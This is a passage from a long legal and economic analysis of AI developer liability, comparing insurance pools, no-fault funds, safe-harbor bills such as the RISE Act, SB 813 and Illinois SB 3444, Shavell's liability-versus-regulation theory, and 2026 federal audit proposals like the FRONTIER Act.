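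Trout argues that developers racing for customers spend too little on safety research, much of which would also benefit their rivals. A specialist insurer with billions at stake would have a reason to pay for that research, inspect models and refuse coverage to reckless companies. Trout leaves out small, frequent accidents because insurance mostly covers them already and customers punish companies for them.

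Insurers would not supply this coverage on their own. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to offer a few hundred million dollars of coverage at 6% to 10% of that amount per year, and probably to refuse much beyond $500 million. Trout therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, with the government threatening to force insurance companies into a joint pool if the developers don't. The precedent is the nuclear industry, whose liability insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

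Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work on AI and cyber insurance Trout discusses, doubt that insurers can judge how risky a particular AI company's technology is. Trout accepts that this will be hard, but points out that an insurer can require a specific precaution without pricing it exactly, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. That seems right for known safeguards, though it helps less with dangers nobody has identified.

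*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers liable without fault for "critical AI occurrences", up to a limit, with compulsory insurance. Victims could claim only against the developer. This is nearly the reverse of the RISE Act, which moves liability from the developer to the user.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory federal program that would charge developers fees and cover their largest losses, beyond what private insurance covers. The program would set each developer's fee according to its risk, using surveys of experts, including the developers themselves. The fees could help fund safety research.

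*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from insurers, AI companies and universities, combines several of these ideas. It suggests a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (which pass extreme losses to investors) and government backstops. According to the report, three companies' models underlie more than 80% of deployments, so one flaw could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Insurers depend on their customers not all having losses at the same time. After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism coverage, which held up construction and air travel. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could cause similar disruption on a larger scale.

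*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a 2021 article on medical AI, argues instead for a no-fault scheme that would pay injured patients whether or not anyone was careless.

Trout's main objection to tax-funded compensation is that a fixed tax, such as the per-barrel tax behind the federal oil spill fund, gives a careless company no reason to improve. Trout argues that such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation. The vaccine tax has the same flaw, since it is 75 cents however safe the vaccine is, but the Food and Drug Administration must approve each vaccine before anyone can sell it. Most general-purpose AI models reach the market without such approval.

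### Could a fund handle AI injuries?

The vaccine program can presume causation because vaccinations leave a dated record and vaccines cause a limited range of injuries. The program's injury table lists 14 injuries for 16 types of vaccine, by KFF's count. A general-purpose model could contribute to a missed tumor, a collapsed footbridge, a fraud or a suicide, and nobody could write a useful table covering such a wide range of harms.

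A table of covered injuries could work for a single use of AI. A fund for AI systems that renew prescriptions, for example, could list overdoses and known drug interactions that appear within a set number of days. The software's logs would show what it had approved and what patient information it had. The fund could pay without deciding whether the developer had tested enough.

Causation is much harder to establish when someone dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Suppose that 5,000 people who had confided in a chatbot die by suicide in a year, and that the chatbot contributed to 100 of the deaths. If the fund presumed causation in every case and paid the vaccine program's $250,000 for a death, it would spend $1.25 billion, of which only $25 million would go to the families it was meant to compensate. If it required direct proof, it could reject almost every claim, as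 the countermeasures program has. A court also has difficulty deciding what caused a death, but it can at least examine the chatbot's design and order the developer to produce its records.

The vaccine program dismissed 4,342 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. KFF attributes the spike to claims about autism, which the program rejected after finding no credible evidence that vaccines were the cause. An AI fund could also settle a shared scientific question once for many claimants, but it might have to reopen the question whenever a new model behaved differently.

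Politics could also influence which injuries are listed. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can change the vaccine injury table after outside review and public comment. The department issued a rule in January 2021 to remove shoulder injuries and later rescinded it. The Congressional Research Service mentions speculation that the current Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., may try to add autism. An official with similar power over AI injuries would face pressure from developers to shorten the list and from plaintiffs' lawyers to lengthen it.

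Funding is a smaller problem, though a yearly charge of 75 cents per user would not compensate many people. With 100 million users, it would raise $75 million. At the vaccine program's lifetime average award, that would compensate about 200 people a year, before any spending on lawyers or staff.

A nuclear-style pool looks more promising for catastrophes, because they are few and each is large enough to investigate thoroughly. If all frontier developers paid into it, the pool could also spare victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack from having to prove which company's model the attacker used, a requirement that defeats many ordinary lawsuits. Victims would still have to show that AI played a substantial part, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The statute should let a court decide what qualifies, rather than leave the decision to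 a cabinet secretary as the SAFETY Act does.

Either kind of fund could pay victims first and then recover the money from a developer that had ignored a known fault or broken the conditions of its safe harbor. Victims would not have to wait for that dispute to end, and developers would keep some of their incentive to be careful. Anyone the fund refused should keep the right to sue, including over the design, because otherwise a mistake by the fund would leave them with nothing.

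## One injury under each rule

The designs differ most clearly when a court applies them to the same facts. In the two invented cases below, a dosing tool injures one patient and a chemical attack kills 150 people.

### A dosing error

Suppose a California clinic uses an AI tool that recommends drug doses. Before releasing it, the developer tested it on 10,000 patient records, 500 of them from people with kidney disease. The tool recommended a dangerous dose for 15 of the 500 kidney patients (3%) and 10 of the other 9,500 patients (about 0.1%). The model card gives only the overall rate of 0.25%, and the developer told nobody outside the company about the kidney result. A doctor who has read the card accepts the tool's dose for a kidney patient, unaware that the risk for such patients is 12 times the published rate. The dose injures the patient, resulting in $2 million in medical costs and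 lost earnings.

#### Ordinary negligence

The patient would probably win against the developer. The developer would struggle to show that it took reasonable care, because publishing a figure it already had would have cost almost nothing. The learned intermediary doctrine would not help, because the developer never adequately warned the doctor.

Under California *Civil Code § 1714.46*, the developer couldn't blame the tool. The main dispute would be over causation. If the doctor admitted never reading model cards, the developer would argue that a better card would have changed nothing. The patient could answer that the developer should have put a warning on the screen or blocked the tool for kidney patients.

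The developer would also argue that the doctor should have checked the dose. Suppose the jury puts 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the doctor. In California, each careless defendant is liable for all of a plaintiff's economic losses, so the patient could collect the $2 million from either. The developer and the doctor would then divide the cost between themselves, with the developer paying $1.4 million and the doctor $600,000.

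#### The RISE Act

The developer would probably not get immunity, so the result would be the same as under ordinary negligence. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) requires "clear and conspicuous documentation" of a product's known limitations and failure modes. The developer might argue that a tool that gives a safe answer for 97% of kidney patients has no such limitation, but that argument is weak when the error rate for these patients is nearly 30 times the rate for everyone else. The parties would also dispute whether the developer's peers break down their results by patient group, because the developer's model card must be at least as rigorous as theirs.

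The patient could defeat the immunity without proving that the doctor would have read the missing documentation. That question matters only later, when the patient has to prove causation.

If a court found the documents adequate, the patient could still argue that the developer was reckless. The patient could also claim that the 0.25% figure was a knowing misrepresentation, since the Act leaves such claims to state law. An accurate average can mislead, but the doctor, rather than the patient, relied on this one.

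If the developer had disclosed the 3% rate and met the other conditions, it would be immune, even though the tool was just as dangerous. A careless doctor would then owe the full $2 million and probably could not recover the developer's $1.4 million share. If the doctor was careful, the patient would bear the loss.

The developer might also be immune if it had never looked at kidney patients separately. It would have had no known limitation to disclose, and its model card would have been adequate unless its peers reported kidney results. So if three developers sold the same tool, and one disclosed the problem, one never looked for it, and one found it and hid it, the Act would probably leave only the last open to an ordinary negligence claim.

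#### SB 813 in three versions

Assume that a private certifier had approved the tool before the injury. Under the March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), the patient would probably recover nothing from anyone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee understood the certification defense to cover end users, so the doctor could have raised it too. The bill covered only injuries "caused by" AI, so the patient might have replied that the doctor's failure to check the dose was a separate cause.

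To hold the developer liable, the patient would have had to prove intentional misconduct. The developer deliberately published only the average, but it would have said it never meant to hurt anyone. The parties might also have disputed whether the certificate covered the version of the tool the clinic was using.

Even if the developer had hidden the 3% figure from the certifier, that might not have mattered, because the bill did not void a certificate when a developer concealed a risk. The developer kept its defense unless the certifier had withdrawn the certificate before the injury.

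The May 2025 version would probably have led to the same result as ordinary negligence. The developer would have started with a presumption of reasonable care, and the doctor would have had no special protection. Under the text CalMatters reproduced, the patient could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and the developer's own test results would very likely have been enough.

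The developer might have argued for the stronger kind of presumption. California's *Evidence Code section 605* reserves that kind for presumptions that serve a wider public policy, such as the stability of property titles. The developer could have cited SB 813's findings, which said that legal safeguards encourage responsible AI development. But winning would have helped it little, because the patient had to prove carelessness anyway.

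Under the law as enacted, certification has no special effect, but the developer could tell the jury about an audit that met a standard identified under the law. The patient would probably still win. The dispute would be over what the auditor saw. If the auditor had reported the 3% rate, the report would help prove that the developer knew about the danger. If the developer had kept the figure from the auditor, the audit would deserve little weight. An audit of the company's internal controls might not have covered dosing errors.

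#### Why the Illinois shield does not apply

Illinois's SB 3444 would not have affected this case. One injured patient is far below the bill's threshold of 100, no weapon was involved, and the model did not act autonomously, because a doctor approved the dose. The bill also protected only companies that had trained a frontier model, and the maker of a dosing tool may have built it on another company's model.

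The shield would not have applied while doctors approved the doses, even if more patients had been injured. A frontier developer could have claimed immunity if its model had controlled infusion pumps by itself and seriously injured 100 people, and if the same conduct by a nurse would have been criminally negligent.

### A chemical attack

Suppose an attacker uses a general-purpose model to help make a toxic gas and releases it in a crowded railway station in Illinois. The attack kills 150 people and causes $1.5 billion in losses, and the attacker has no money. The developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes gave useful help with chemical weapons, and the developer released the model with a filter that a careful company would have improved.

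Under ordinary law, the victims could recover up to $1.5 billion from the developer, but they would have a harder case than the kidney patient. They would have to prove which model the attacker used and that a better filter would probably have stopped the attack. The developer would argue that the attacker could have found the same instructions elsewhere and deserved most of the blame. Depending on the rule for shared fault, a court might order the developer to pay the full amount or only its own share, which would be $300 million if it were 20% at fault.

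Under SB 3444, the victims would probably recover nothing from the developer if it had published the required documents and followed its safety protocol until release. The 150 deaths would meet the threshold by themselves. The victims' best argument would be that releasing the model with a weak filter after those test results was reckless rather than careless, and most of the lawsuit would be about that distinction.

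The bill would also have given the developer two ways to win on causation. Its immunity covered only harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", so the developer could claim immunity if the model had materially helped the attacker. Otherwise, the victims would have trouble proving causation in an ordinary negligence claim.

How the attacker used the model would also matter. Suppose the attacker had used it to hack the railway's signals, directing each step, and the resulting collision had killed the same number of people. SB 3444 would not have affected the victims' rights, because the attack would have involved no chemical weapon and the model would not have acted autonomously.

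#### A $500 million cap

Suppose instead that the legislature had copied the SAFETY Act's cap without its terrorism condition, and required the developer to carry $500 million of insurance. The victims would still have to prove negligence. If they won the full $1.5 billion, the developer would owe them $500 million, or about 33 cents for each dollar of loss. The remaining $1 billion would fall on the victims, their own insurers and the public. If the developer owed only its $300 million share, the cap would not reduce what it paid.

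Under the U.S. Code, the SAFETY Act's $500 million cap includes claims for contribution and indemnity. If a careless deployer had paid some of the victims and then sought reimbursement, the money would come out of the same $500 million, which could leave less for the other victims.

The Act's rule on other compensation could leave the victims with even less. Suppose their own insurance and government benefits paid $400 million. The Act reduces a plaintiff's "recovery" by such payments, but doesn't specify whether a court should subtract them before or after applying the cap. If the court subtracted them first, the victims would have $1.1 billion in claims left and would still get the full $500 million from the developer, leaving $600 million uncovered. If it applied the cap first, the developer would owe only $100 million, leaving $1 billion uncovered. An AI law that copied the cap should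 require courts to subtract the other payments first.

If the developer also had the equivalent of SAFETY Act certification, the victims would probably get nothing, despite the compulsory insurance. Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, and a developer with a complete defense owes nothing.

### The designs side by side

The table also includes SB 315 (the Illinois audit law) and the defenses against regulators, but none of these would protect the developer in either invented case. "Ordinary rules" means that the developer pays if the injured person proves a claim. Otherwise the loss falls on another careless party or on the injured person.

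| Design | What the developer must do | Who checks it | Protection | What forfeits it | Who bears the uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Take reasonable care | A court, after an injury | None | Not applicable | Ordinary rules |
| SAFETY Act designation | Show that the product is useful; carry insurance | DHS, in advance | Cap on liability for terrorist attacks | A major change outside the approved description | Victims, above the cap |
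| SAFETY Act certification | Also submit safety and hazard analyses | DHS, in advance | Near-immunity for terrorist attacks | Fraud or willful misconduct in the application | Victims |
| RISE Act | Publish a model card and specification; disclose known faults | Nobody until a lawsuit | Immunity for errors in professional use | Inadequate documents, recklessness, or a late update that causes harm | A careless professional, otherwise the client |
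| SB 813, March 2025 | Get a certificate | A private certifier | Complete defense for any defendant | Intentional misconduct or loss of the certificate | The injured person |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Get a certificate | A private certifier | Presumption of reasonable care | Contrary evidence | Ordinary rules |
| SB 813, enacted | Nothing; an audit is optional | A private auditor | The jury may consider the audit | Not applicable | Ordinary rules |
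| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a protocol and report and follow the protocol until release, or accept European rules or federal testing | Nobody until a lawsuit | Immunity for certain disasters | Missing documents, recklessness or intent | Victims |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year | A private auditor and the state | None in injury suits | Not applicable | Ordinary rules |
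| Utah HB 452 | File and follow a chatbot safety policy | The state, after a suspected violation | Defense to violations of that law | Breaking the policy | Ordinary rules |
| Texas HB 149 | Discover its own violation | The state, after a suspected violation | Defense to state penalties | No express rule | Ordinary rules |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (replaced) | Find and cure its own violation; follow a risk framework | The state, after a suspected violation | Defense to state enforcement | Failure to cure or to follow the framework | Ordinary rules |
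| Ohio Data Protection Act | Follow a recognized cybersecurity framework | A court, after a breach | Complete defense to data breach tort claims | A program that falls short of the framework | People whose data hackers stole |

### Patterns across the designs

Laws and bills that offer developers more protection do not generally require more scrutiny. The RISE Act and SB 3444 offer immunity in exchange for documents that nobody has to review before an injury. The enacted SB 813 and SB 315 involve outside auditors, but an audit gives the developer at most some evidence for the jury. The SAFETY Act is the main exception, because a government department examines the product before granting the Act's strongest protection. An AI law could likewise reserve immunity for models that pass the hardest review.

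Several of the designs also penalize a developer that knows about a fault more than one that doesn't. A developer usually loses protection if it acts recklessly or intentionally, commits fraud or hides a known fault, and each of these is easier to prove if the developer has tested thoroughly. Under ordinary negligence, by contrast, a jury can find that failing to test was itself careless. Texas and Colorado reward developers for finding violations, but only when the state sues.

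Few of the rules make protection depend on fixing the product. The simplest way to help the kidney patient would have been to correct the tool or block it for people with kidney disease. Under the RISE Act, a warning would be enough. The March 2025 version of SB 813 left repairs to the certifier's plan, while Colorado made a cure part of the defense.

A developer's protection often depends on facts that have little to do with how careful it was. The user's professional license matters under the RISE Act, and the number of victims and the type of attack matter under SB 3444. Of these designs, only the March 2025 version of SB 813 could have blocked the suits that families are now bringing over consumer chatbots.

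## Liability incentives compared with direct testing duties

A legislature that wants AI developers to test their models can offer them protection from lawsuits, order them to test and fine those that refuse, or leave the law unchanged and rely on the threat of damages. Economists developed much of the theory for choosing between direct orders and the threat of damages in the 1980s, with hazards such as pollution in mind.

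### Shavell's four factors

The usual starting point is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984). Shavell considers whether the company or the government knows more about a risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when the company knows more, because it lets the company choose its precautions. Regulation works better when the company could not pay or would probably escape a lawsuit.

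A frontier developer knows more than any agency about how it trained a model, what its tests found and which safeguards it could add cheaply. But it may know less than the government about how much harm a capability could do. Suppose a model explains one step in making a nerve agent. The developer knows how often its filter misses the question, while government weapons experts know whether that step usually stops amateurs. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) analyzes this kind of divided knowledge. If the company underestimates the part of the risk that only the regulator understands, it takes too little care under liability alone, and a required standard can correct this.

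American agencies are not yet well prepared to set such standards. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the problem apparently surprised officials, who improvised with powers Congress never designed for AI. Because an agency cannot build expertise in a few months, Bullock wants Congress to start now, even if the first rules are modest.

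The chance of a lawsuit depends on the type of injury. A family with a log of a teenager's conversations knows which company to sue. If a chatbot gives a million people slightly bad financial advice, few of them will notice, and even fewer will find a lawyer, although a class action might help by combining their claims. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

Liability is normally cheaper to administer than direct testing duties, because courts get involved only after an injury, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies too. Frontier AI is unusual because there are few developers to inspect. A House draft from June 2026 would authorize $100 million a year for the federal agency in charge, which is small compared with the cost of the disasters the agency is meant to prevent. Inspecting every company that builds a product on another company's model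 would cost far more.

For AI, the four factors favor required tests for rare disasters and liability for ordinary injuries such as those caused by a wrong dose. Shavell similarly distinguished typical accidents from major hazards to health or the environment.

### A test that a developer would skip

Suppose a $100 million test would cut the chance of a $50 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The test would reduce the expected harm from $500 million to $250 million, saving society much more than it costs. A developer that could pay the full $50 billion and was certain to be sued would save the same $250 million in expected damages, so it would run the test. A developer that could lose only $10 billion would save 0.5% of that, or $50 million, so it would skip the test.

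Shavell expresses the problem with two formulas. Society wants the company to choose the spending on care, *x*, that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *h* is the harm. The company instead minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the most the company can pay. In the example, the developer runs the test only if *q* × min(*h*, *y*) is at least $20 billion. A company with $30 billion would still skip it if victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm.

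The largest developers might pass this test. Anthropic, reportedly valued at $900 billion, could probably survive a $50 billion judgment. But a valuation isn't cash, and investors could mark it down sharply after a disaster. The harm could also be larger. If it were $2 trillion and the probabilities stayed the same, halving the risk would be worth $10 billion to society but at most $4.5 billion to a company with $900 billion to lose. The company would reject a $5 billion precaution, even though society would gain twice that amount.

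A mandate avoids this problem because the developer has to run the test regardless of how much it could pay after a disaster. But the penalty for skipping the test has to be large enough to deter this. A first violation of Illinois's SB 315 costs at most $1 million, a hundredth of the price of this test. A penalty of $1 million a day would exceed that price after 100 days, and a ban on releasing an untested model would probably work faster.

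### Using a mandate and liability together

A regulator often has to set one standard for companies whose risks differ. Suppose the $100 million test would halve a 1% risk at each of two developers, but the riskier one could cause $50 billion of harm and the safer one $10 billion. The test prevents $250 million of expected harm at the riskier developer and only $50 million at the safer one. A regulator that can't tell them apart does best to require it of both, for a net gain of $100 million.

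If both developers could pay damages in full and were certain to be sued, liability alone would do better than a direct testing duty. Only the riskier developer would buy the test, for a net gain of $150 million. But if the riskier developer could lose no more than $10 billion, neither would buy it.

Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best when liability works imperfectly. The required standard sets a minimum, and companies that know they are unusually dangerous do more than it requires to avoid paying damages. The regulator can then set a lower minimum than it would without liability, which saves safer companies money. If companies have so little to lose, or are sued so rarely, that none would exceed the standard, liability neither improves nor worsens the outcome in the model.

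A safe harbor tied to the standard removes the reason to exceed it. Under Shavell's assumptions, it is therefore better to impose a mandate and leave liability in place, as Illinois did.

Those assumptions leave out that courts may make mistakes and that test results may become evidence against the developer. A mandate solves part of the evidence problem, since a developer that has to test can't avoid a bad result by not testing. But the developer can still test half-heartedly and write down as little as possible, so the regulator would have to specify what the tests cover and which records the developer keeps.

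### The case for conditional protection

The best economic argument for a safe harbor is that courts make mistakes. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) models a market in which courts sometimes hold safe companies liable by mistake, and in which the companies' products benefit society more than they benefit the companies. Fear of mistaken verdicts then keeps useful products off the market. A regulator that examines products in advance can protect the makers of safe ones from liability, even if it makes mistakes too.

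Schwartzstein and Shleifer would exempt a company that meets the standard from damages entirely if society would be better off with its product even if the company were careless. Otherwise, they would only reduce the damages. They think full protection might suit some drugs with very high social benefits, but not cars or airplanes.

A careless developer's model may still be worth having if the worst it does is give bad tax advice, but not if the carelessness adds a serious risk of a pandemic. For catastrophic risks, the theory therefore supports reduced damages at most. It also leaves out companies that can't pay the damages they owe, and this inability to pay is the main weakness of liability for such risks.

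The most developed proposal for AI is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that chose to join. A certified developer would not be liable when somebody misused its model to hurt others, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. Ball's plan is narrower than the March 2025 version of SB 813, because a patient could still sue over a model's own dosing error. It would probably block an ordinary negligence claim over a chemical attack.

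Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a related idea called regulatory markets. The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licensed private regulators compete to achieve it. But companies would have to buy these regulators' services, so the scheme doesn't need a liability shield to attract customers.

Advocates of private governance argue that it adapts faster, because a private body can revise a test in weeks while an agency may need months to change a rule. This is a good reason to let private experts design and run the tests, but it is little reason to let a passing result defeat a lawsuit, since a legislature can also use private experts to carry out a testing mandate.

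A safe harbor can encourage voluntary testing when legislators lack the votes for a mandate, but it may mostly attract developers that liability already gives a strong reason to be careful. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year and each developer has a 1% yearly chance of a judgment large enough to bankrupt it. A company with $100 billion to lose would join because it would save up to $1 billion a year in expected damages. A start-up with $100 million to lose would save at most $1 million, so it would stay out, even though liability gives it less reason to be careful.

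Legal certainty is harder to provide without protection from liability. A developer that has passed every required test still can't predict what a jury will decide, and juries in different states may disagree. One compromise would be to protect developers from punitive damages only, if they pass a demanding outside test. Punitive damages are the least predictable part of a verdict, and they made up most of what the jury ordered Tesla to pay in *Benavides*. Injured people would still get compensation.

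### The case against

Gabriel Weil wants to use punitive damages to prevent catastrophes, so would probably reject that compromise. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that developers should pay for disasters they risked as well as for the harm they caused. Because a developer that causes a $1 trillion catastrophe will never be able to pay for most of it, the paper argues that courts have to charge for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

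Suppose a model causes a $10 million accident of a kind that had a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe was $200 million. Under Weil's approach, a court could add that $200 million to the $10 million as punitive damages, while the developer can still afford to pay. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe, using whatever precautions it thinks will work best.

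Weil's proposal is ingenious, but nobody knows the probability it depends on. Jurors would have to estimate the 1 in 5,000 chance from expert testimony about an event that never happened. Most states also reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct. An award of 20 times the compensatory damages would face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten times or more are acceptable. Weil recognizes that the law would have to change. Some catastrophes may also happen without a smaller accident first, which would leave no earlier case in which to award these damages.

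Weil supports strict liability partly because he thinks developers understand their systems better than regulators do. Supporters of a safe harbor can reply that lawsuits are too slow and erratic to guide a company that releases several models a year. This reply has some force while so few AI cases have reached a verdict, but it is weaker when a developer already knows about a specific danger.

Private testing may itself depend on liability. Bullock expects Illinois's auditors to compete by lowering their standards, as critics of SB 813 predicted its certifiers would. Bullock warns that eventually only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit will discourage developers from hiring an auditor who approves them without real scrutiny. If that auditor's approval also defeated the lawsuit, the deterrent would be gone. A government that licenses and inspects the auditors could prevent some of this,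 but it would need the expertise to recognize a bad audit.

Mandates, too, can produce token compliance. xAI has complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that Bullock describes as "barebones". The state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors usually provide. A plaintiff's lawyer could at least ask a jury to compare the frameworks, which is another reason to keep liability alongside the mandate.

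### Two House proposals with mandatory audits

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026. The draft would require every developer that trains frontier models and has more than $500 million in revenue to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor like those in California's SB 813. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the IVO would check every six months whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether its precautions were adequate. Illinois requires auditors to check only whether the developer followed its framework.

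The draft would not protect developers from injury suits. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office says it expressly preserves "common law remedies", which include negligence claims. IVOs, however, would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited.

Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the harm from its preemption of state laws outweighed the good in the rest. Bullock also noted that it left unclear what would happen if an IVO found a developer's precautions inadequate. A developer might satisfy the law by hiring an IVO and sharing its files, even if it then ignored the IVO's advice.

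Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with four other sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, a frontier developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. One that has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would also need an IVO to assess its precautions at least every six months. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million per day.

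#### What counts as safe enough

The IVO would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard is less demanding than negligence law. Suppose a model is expected to bring $1 trillion in benefits and carries the 1% risk of a $50 billion harm. The benefits far outweigh the $500 million of expected harm, so the model would pass even if its developer had skipped a $100 million test that would halve the risk. Under the Hand formula, a court would compare the cost of the test with the $250 million reduction in expected harm, and skipping it would look careless. Negligence claims would therefore still give a developer that had passed every assessment a reason to run such tests.

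When an IVO recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer sends the opinion to the Commerce Department. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the correction. But if the risk is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce can order the model suspended or restricted, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for violating the order. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary can renew a final order after a new finding.

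#### Immunity for the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for a death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act. An IVO that followed the Act and the government's rules could not be found to have committed it. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO.

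Limiting the liability of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is easier to defend than immunity for developers. An IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and could never pay for a $50 billion disaster, so unlimited liability could drive good auditors away without doing much for victims. Victims could still sue the developer, which made the decisions and has more money.

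The immunity removes one reason for an IVO to be thorough, and the bill relies on licensing to provide another. The Commerce Department would have to write rules for revoking the license of an IVO whose clients fell short of acceptable mitigation. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. An IVO would therefore have good reason to put every serious weakness in writing.

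Those written warnings could help victims. The bill exempts government-held reports from public records requests, but it doesn't make them privileged in court. A plaintiff could demand the IVO's report in discovery and show the jury which recommendation the developer had ignored.

#### State law under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A federal audit requirement could therefore replace Illinois's.

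Ordinary negligence and product liability suits should survive, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. But the bill doesn't mention common law remedies by name, although the June draft apparently did. A developer might cite *Riegel*, in which the Supreme Court treated damages as a kind of state requirement, and argue that a verdict for inadequate outside testing imposes a forbidden duty. The clause on generally applicable laws is a strong answer, but naming common law remedies in the bill would prevent the argument.

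States could also still pass liability shields. The bill blocks only state rules that impose obligations on developers, and a shield imposes none.

### Developer liability in other federal proposals

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommended that Congress bar states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Like Ball's plan, this proposal concerns misuse, but it would not require developers to test anything or join a certification program. It is unclear whether "penalizing" covers only fines or also damages that a jury awards to victims.

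The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would increase liability. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would impose a duty of care on developers and let injured people, the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general sue over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also replace some state AI rules with national ones, so preemption of state AI law doesn't have to come with protection from lawsuits.

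An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, relies on direct testing. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Government experts would run the program, so a developer could not choose a lenient examiner.

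A statutory duty of care falls between a testing mandate and ordinary negligence. Congress would impose the duty in advance but leave regulators or courts to decide what it requires, so developers would have less certainty than a list of tests would give them. Senators including Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, discussed such a duty in September 2026. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of their motivation. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16 the chance of passing anything before the elections was almost gone. The talks stalled soon afterward.

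Trahan, who helped write the audit mandate, also proposed October's CLAIM Act, which would make developers easier to sue. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Together, Trahan's two bills come close to the combination Shavell's model favors. They would require outside assessment of the largest developers and strengthen the threat of damages for developers that do no more than the law requires.

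### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in a September listing (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Like the RISE Act, it will expire with the current Congress in January.

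Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. According to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters, they are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI and address company liability. That makes a broad federal liability shield for developers less likely in the next Congress, though a compromise could still include a narrow one.

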